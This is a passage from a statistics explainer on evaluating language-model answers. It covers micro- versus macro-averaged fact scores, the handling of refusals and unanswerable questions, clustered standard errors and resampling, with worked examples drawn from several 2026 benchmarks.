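Dividing both sides by mean(n) gives:

micro − macro = Cov(n, p) / mean(n)

In the example, mean(n × p) is 7, mean(n) is 9 and mean(p) is 0.5. The covariance is therefore 7 − 9 × 0.5 = 2.5, and dividing it by mean(n) gives the gap of 27.8 points.

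The micro-average and the macro-average agree when the number of facts in a question is unrelated to how well the model does on it, as when every question has the same number of facts or the same rate. The micro-average is higher if the model does better on questions with many facts, and lower if it does worse on them.

On some real tests, the choice of average doesn't affect the ranking. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) has 120 expert-level questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. The reference answers contain 5,414 facts, about 45 per question, and a response is scored by the share of these facts it includes. When all facts were pooled, GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 59.3%, Claude Opus 4.7 56.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 45.7%. Averaging the per-question scores gave the same ranking.

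*TaxoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI research agents can find the papers that experts chose for their surveys, reports a similar result. Averaging recall by survey instead of pooling the papers raised it by 0.5 to 1.7 points and left all seven agents in the same order. The difference is in the opposite direction from the lease example because the agents tended to do slightly better on surveys with fewer papers. It is small here but could be larger in other tests.

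### What each average estimates

The micro-average is the chance that a random fact from the whole test is right, while the macro-average is the expected quality of the answer to a random question.

A property company that runs a model over its leases to fill a database needs the micro-average, because each fact goes into a field and the company wants to know what share of the fields will be wrong. The macro-average is more useful for tenants who each ask one question. The tenant who asked about the boiler got no correct facts, and another tenant's excellent list of 20 duties doesn't make up for that. For most document question answering, the macro-average therefore seems the better headline figure, if the test questions resemble the ones people will ask.

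Medical statisticians have also studied this problem. They call a group of related observations, such as one patient's teeth, a cluster, and they call cluster size *informative* when the outcome depends on it. For example, dental patients with fewer teeth tend to have less healthy teeth (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, 2014). An average over teeth will then indicate better dental health than an average over patients. Similarly, *Inference on the marginal distribution of clustered data with informative cluster size* (2018) notes that specialist surgeons who treat many patients may have better results than surgeons who treat few. An average over patients may then show better results than an average over surgeons.

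Either average can be appropriate, but it is a mistake to compute one and interpret it as the other. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, which gives guidance for trials that assign whole groups (clusters), such as hospitals, to a treatment, treats them as different quantities, one for researchers interested in individuals and one for those interested in clusters. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023) warn in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* that a method for estimating one can be biased for the other when outcomes or treatment effects vary with cluster size.

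You can easily switch from one average to the other by changing the weights. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* describes weighting each observation by one divided by the size of its cluster, which gives every cluster a total weight of 1. In the lease example, each fact about the boiler would get a weight of 1/2 and each fact about the tenant's duties 1/20, so one boiler fact would count as much as ten facts about duties.

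The main drawback of the macro-average is that it can give a single fact a lot of weight. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well AI systems understand people from long records of their conversations, includes an example. One part checks whether a search method finds the right turn in a conversation, using seven people with between 1 and 213 test items each. A simple word-matching method scored 0.424 when averaged by person but 0.248 when all items were pooled. The person with one item was the only one above 0.400, so the method must have got that item right. Leaving it out would cut the average by person to about 0.33.

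A lucky score on one two-fact question barely changes an average over 500 questions. With only seven groups, the pooled figure should be reported alongside the average, as *RealCompanion* does.

### How a system can set its own weights

A micro-average weights each question by the denominator of its score. For recall, the denominator is the number of gold facts, so a 20-fact question gets ten times the weight of a two-fact question. People can disagree about whether it should, but the weights are the same for every system because a system's answers don't affect the number of gold facts.

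For precision, the denominator is the number of facts in the answer. A system that writes at length on one question gives that question more weight in its own score. Suppose systems X and Y each answer the same two questions:

| System | Question 1 | Question 2 | Macro-average | Micro-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2/2 (100%) | 12/20 (60%) | 80% | 14/22 (63.6%) |
| Y | 19/20 (95%) | 1/2 (50%) | 72.5% | 20/22 (90.9%) |

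X is more precise than Y on both questions, but its pooled precision is 27 points lower, an example of Simpson's paradox. Both systems were less precise on the second question, but X wrote 20 facabout it and Y wrote only two. Pooled precision therefore depends partly on which questions a system answers at length. An extractor that splits some answers into too many facts can have the same effect.

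This reversal can't happen with recall. The weights are the same for both systems, so a system with higher recall on every question must also have higher recall overall. Micro- and macro-averaged recall can still disagree when each system does better on a different question. Suppose system A conveys 18 of 20 gold facts on a long question and 0 of 2 on a short one, while system B conveys 14 of 20 and 2 of 2. System A has higher micro-averaged recall (81.8% to 72.7%) but lower macro-averaged recall (45% to 85%).

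The denominator of the consistency rate, C / (C + H + O), depends partly on the gold facts, as in recall, and partly on the system's output, as in precision. If a wrong value counts as both a hallucination and an omission, the denominator is the number of gold facts plus the number of hallucinated ones, so a system can increase a question's weight in the pooled rate by inventing facts. Suppose two systems answer two questions with ten gold facts each. System A conveys all ten on the first question, then five on the second along with 15 invented facts, for rates of 10/10 and 5/25. System B invents nothing and conveys nine and one, for rates of 9/10 and 1/10. System A has the higher rate on each question, but its pooled rate is 15/35, or 43%, against 10/20, or 50%, for System B. A team that prefers the pooled ranking because 15 inventions are a lot, as many people would, should penalize inventions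 explicitly, as in a score weighted by harm, instead of relying on a side effect of pooling.

In DocScope, Feng and colleagues report a micro-averaged fact score, but they compute it only on gold pages that the model found, so that failing to find a page doesn't also count as failing to read it. This is sensible for locating the source of an error, but it leaves facts on missed pages out of the score. Qwen3-VL-8B found 32.0% of the gold pages and had a fact score of 52.0%, while the larger Qwen3-VL-32B found 68.0% and had a fact score of 48.9%. The larger model was far ahead on final answers, 51.8% to 34.1%, so someone who compared only the fact scores would pick the weaker model.

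### Averaging F1 and the consistency rate

With F1, we must also choose whether to compute it for each answer and then average the scores, or compute it once from the mean precision and mean recall. Suppose one answer has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2, and another has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1.0. Each has an F1 of 0.33, so the mean F1 is 0.33. But the mean precision and mean recall are both 0.6, so F1 computed from those means is 0.6. Either figure can appear in papers as "macro-F1". The mean of the separate F1 scores describes these answers better, since both answers were poor.

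The table of search results in *TaxoBench* reports F1 as the harmonic mean of a micro-averaged recall, which weighs papers equally, and a macro-averaged precision, which weighs surveys equally. *TaxoBench* states this and tested six possible definitions of recall to confirm which one matched the published column.

The formula for converting F1 to the consistency rate, F / (2 − F), works for a single answer and for pooled counts, but not for macro-averages. Suppose one system has an F1 of 0.5 on each of two questions, while a second has 0.9 and 0. The first system has the higher mean F1, 0.50 to 0.45. Its consistency rate is 0.33 on both questions, while the second system's rates are 0.82 and 0, so the second has the higher mean consistency rate, 0.41 to 0.33. The ranking reverses because the conversion lowers middling scores more than scores near 0 or 1. A team that wants to average both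 scores by question has to convert each question's F1 before taking the mean.

### Refusals and questions with no answer

A refusal contains no facts, so it doesn't change pooled precision. Its effect on pooled recall depends on how many gold facts the question has. Suppose a test has one question with 20 gold facts and nine with four each. A model refuses one question and answers the other nine perfectly.

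| Refused question | Pooled precision | Pooled recall | Macro-averaged recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with 4 gold facts | 100% | 52/56 (92.9%) | 90% |
| The one with 20 gold facts | 100% | 36/56 (64.3%) | 90% |

Since the answers contain no hallucinations, the consistency rate equals recall in every case. With pooling, refusing the long question lowers the rate five times as much as refusing a short one. That is right for the company filling its database, because refusing the long question leaves 20 fields empty. It makes less sense for the tenants, because either refusal leaves one tenant without an answer.

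Refused questions are a problem for macro-averaged precision because their precision is 0/0. Leaving them out, as FActScore does, lets a model raise its score by refusing the questions it does worst on. If the rates in the three-question example were precisions, refusing the boiler question would raise the macro-average from 50% to 75% and the micro-average from 77.8% to 84%. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), which compares training and prompting methods meant to reduce false statements, recommends reporting the number of claims and the refusal rate alongside the scores.

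If the document doesn't answer a question, the correct response is to refuse. Such a question has no gold facts, so a correct refusal has C = H = O = 0 and its consistency rate is again 0/0, while any invented answer gets 0. In a pooled score, a correct refusal earns no credit, but invented facts still lower the score. To compute a macro-average, the evaluator has to assign the refusal a value.

When there is nothing to find and a model proposes nothing, the obvious score is 100%, because the model did exactly what it should. *ARIES* (D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues, 2023) shows that this choice can affect a comparison. The task was to match reviewers' comments on scientific papers with the edits made in response, and 111 of the 196 test comments had no matching edit in the text. A model that proposed no edits for one of those 111 comments got an F1 of 100.

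Two versions of a model called DeBERTa had nearly equal micro-averaged F1 scores, 10.8 and 10.0. On the macro-average, which gave each paper equal weight, they scored 18.6 and 10.7. The higher-scoring version was more cautious, proposing a match for 3% of the possible pairs, while the other proposed one for 17%. Only 1.7% of the pairs were true matches. The cautious version got a perfect score on an extra 12% of the papers, but D'Arcy and colleagues report that it typically did worse than the other on papers that did have matches.

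The same convention in document question answering would reward a model that refuses every question. Its macro-average would be a harmless 7% if 7% of the questions had no answer, as in DocScope. If half of them had no answer, it would get 50% and might score higher than a system that tries to answer.

It is safer to leave unanswerable questions out of the fact score and report the share of correct refusals separately. Feng and colleagues leave them out of the fact score, and they also report the accuracy of final answers separately for answerable and unanswerable questions. GPT-5.4 was right on 64.0% of the answerable questions and 44.9% of the unanswerable ones, while Qwen3-VL-235B was right on 48.9% and 85.7%. Over all questions, GPT-5.4 was ahead, 62.7% to 51.4%, because few questions were unanswerable. If the test had contained equal numbers of both kinds, Qwen would have led 67% to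 54%. A team whose users often ask about things that aren't in the documents should look at the separate figures.

### Why long answers are rarely all right

An all-or-nothing verdict, which is harsher on longer answers, makes the number of facts matter even more. If a model gets every fact right with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, its expected micro- and macro-averages are both 95%, but its chance of a fully right answer depends on the length:

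| Facts in the answer | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 20 | 36% |

This model would therefore look poor on a test of 20-fact questions and good on a test of two-fact questions, even though its accuracy per fact is the same on both. All-or-nothing scores from two tests aren't comparable unless the tests' questions need similar numbers of facts.

Matcher errors build up in the same way. If a matcher passes 95% of consistent facts and its errors are independent, it will pass only 36% of perfect 20-fact answers. A team that uses an all-or-nothing verdict on long answers therefore needs a much more accurate matcher than a team that reports an average.

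Facts in an answer are seldom independent, so the share of fully correct answers is usually higher than this calculation gives. If a model got either every fact in an answer right or every fact wrong, 95% accuracy per fact would mean that 95% of the answers were fully correct, whatever their length. Comparing the actual share with the calculated one quickly shows whether errors are spread across many answers or concentrated in a few.

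### How many facts a test is really worth

Errors concentrated in a few answers also make an average less certain than it looks. If a model reads the wrong clause, it may get the fee, the notice period and the earliest date all wrong. Ten facts from one answer therefore provide less information about the model than ten facts from ten answers.

The usual correction is the *design effect*. Let m be the number of facts in each answer and ρ the correlation between two facts from the same answer in whether they are right. Then:

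design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of facts by the design effect gives the number of independent facts that would be equally informative. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 1,000 facts from 100 answers are as informative as about 270 independent facts. At a rate of 80%, the margin of a 95% interval is 4.8 points instead of the 2.5 that 1,000 independent facts would give. An interval with a margin of 2.5 points would cover the true rate only about 69% of the time.

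When answers differ in length, the formula for a pooled rate becomes:

design effect = 1 + (Σm² / Σm − 1) × ρ

One answer with many facts can make a pooled score much less reliable. Suppose three answers have 20, 5 and 2 facts. The mean is 9 facts per answer, but the mean weighted by number of facts, Σm² / Σm, is 429/27, or 15.9. If the correlation between facts in the same answer is ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + (15.9 − 1) × 0.3, or 5.5, so the 27 facts give about as much information as five independent ones.

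It can even make the micro-average noisier than the macro-average, although pooling the facts seems to use the data more fully. If every fact in the example has the same chance of being right and ρ is 0, the macro-average is as precise as an average over 12 independent facts, and the micro-average is as precise as one over 27. When ρ is 0.3, those numbers fall to about six for the macro-average and about five for the micro-average.

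There is no need to estimate ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error that adds up the errors that items in the same group share. (A 95% margin is about 1.96 standard errors.) For a pooled fact rate, it reduces to:

standard error = √( Σ (C − n × micro)² ) / N

C is the number of consistent facts in a question, n is its number of scored facts, the sum runs over all questions and N is the total number of facts. In the three-question example, the differences in brackets are 2.44, −0.89 and −1.56, which gives a standard error of 11.2 points. Treating the 27 facts as independent would give a standard error of 8.0 points. Three questions are far too few for a reliable interval, but the calculation is the same for 300. The macro-average is simpler because each question contributes one number, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the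 question rates divided by the square root of the number of questions.

Miller applied the correction to existing tests, where the groups are related questions rather than facts within an answer. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, the corrected standard error was 1.34 points, 3.05 times the naive 0.44. With a ratio that large, a naive 95% interval covers the true score only about 48% of the time. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The effect can be small, but it has to be computed to find out.

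Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, measured such failures by simulating data with a known true score. The task was to sort observations into three classes, a setting where micro-F1 equals accuracy. In the worst case, nominal 95% intervals that ignored the clusters covered the true micro-F1 only 28.3% of the time. That simulation had 200 clusters, and coverage was almost the same with 50 (29.2%), so collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't have fixed the problem. Intervals that accounted for clusters covered the true micro-F1 between 91% and 95% of the time.

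The 28.3% coverage comes from clusters of 100 to 300 observations, where all the observations in a cluster were strongly related. When only neighboring observations were strongly related, naive coverage was between 85% and 92%. Most answers have far fewer than 100 facts, so a naive interval for a fact score should usually cover the true value more than 28% of the time.

Treating repeated measurements of the same person as independent can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Hong and colleagues also tested a model that recognizes people's activities from smartphone sensors, using many measurements from each of 25 people. The model scored 0.774 against a target of 0.755. When every measurement was treated as independent, the p-value was below 0.001, which looks like strong evidence that the model beat the target. But the p-value rose to 0.181 when the measurements were grouped by person, which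 is weak evidence at best.

Confidence intervals can be unreliable when failures are rare. In the simulations where only 1% of observations belonged to the class of interest and observations were strongly related, even the intervals for F1 that allowed for clusters covered the true value only about 80% of the time with 200 clusters, and less than half the time with 25. Hallucinations may be that rare in a good system. If a test finds none, the formula above wrongly gives a margin of zero, so it is better to count answers. With no hallucinations in 100 independent answers, the true share of answers containing one could still be as high as 3%.

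### Resampling whole questions

Resampling gives a confidence interval for pooled precision, F1 and other ratios, which are awkward to handle with formulas. For a test with 300 questions, a program draws 300 questions at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score from all the facts of the drawn questions. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the scores is the 95% confidence interval. The program must draw whole questions because drawing single facts would treat facts from the same question as independent.

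If several questions are about the same document, the program should draw whole documents rather than individual questions. Hong and colleagues advise grouping at the highest level that is still independent. DocScope has about four questions per document, with a maximum of 17, and one badly scanned report could spoil every question about it.

To compare two systems, the program should keep their answers to the same question together and compute the difference in each round. Some questions are hard for every system, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the difference. If the two systems' question scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference between their macro-averages. Miller calls this reduction "free" and recommends pairing wherever both systems answered the same questions.

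Running a system again on the same questions shows how much its score varies between runs, but not how much the score depends on which questions were chosen. Shaik and colleagues collected three responses per question from each system and graded each response three times. They built their intervals from the three sets of responses, since gradings of the same response aren't independent. The margin for GPT-5.5 Thinking on the same 120 questions was 1.11 points. If question scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the choice of questions alone would give the average by question a margin of about 3.6 points. GPT-5.5 Thinking's lead of 2.5 points over Claude Opus 4.7 is therefore reliable for these questions, but it may not hold for another set.

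### What to report

A paper should report both averages, because doing so takes no extra work and the gap between them is useful to readers. In the lease example, the gap of 27.8 points means the model does much better on the long questions, and readers will want to know why. The paper should also state which average is the main result and whether it was chosen because readers care about facts or about answers.

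The words "micro" and "macro" aren't enough to identify a score, because papers use them differently. In *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), a study of language models that judge search results, the micro-average is the mean of scores computed separately for 4,858 query-document pairs, which is a macro-average over pairs by the definitions used here. In *ARIES*, the macro-average is over papers, and in other work it is over tasks. A longer label such as "mean of the consistency rates of 300 questions" is unambiguous.

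*SOPO* (2026), which trains models to mark the hallucinated parts of a text, could not directly compare its results with those of an earlier method, RL4HS. The RL4HS paper had averaged F1 over tasks, while the benchmark and the other methods pooled all the cases. The *SOPO* team had to work out the underlying counts from the published scores for each task before it could compute a comparable figure.

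A small file with one row per question would have made that unnecessary. Each row needs the numbers of consistent, hallucinated and omitted facts, the numbers of facts in the answer and on the gold list, whether the model refused, whether the question had an answer, and which document the question came from. Readers could then compute either average, change the rule for refusals or resample by document. The paper should still report the numbers of questions and documents alongside the number of facts, because 5,414 facts sounds like much more evidence than 120 questions.
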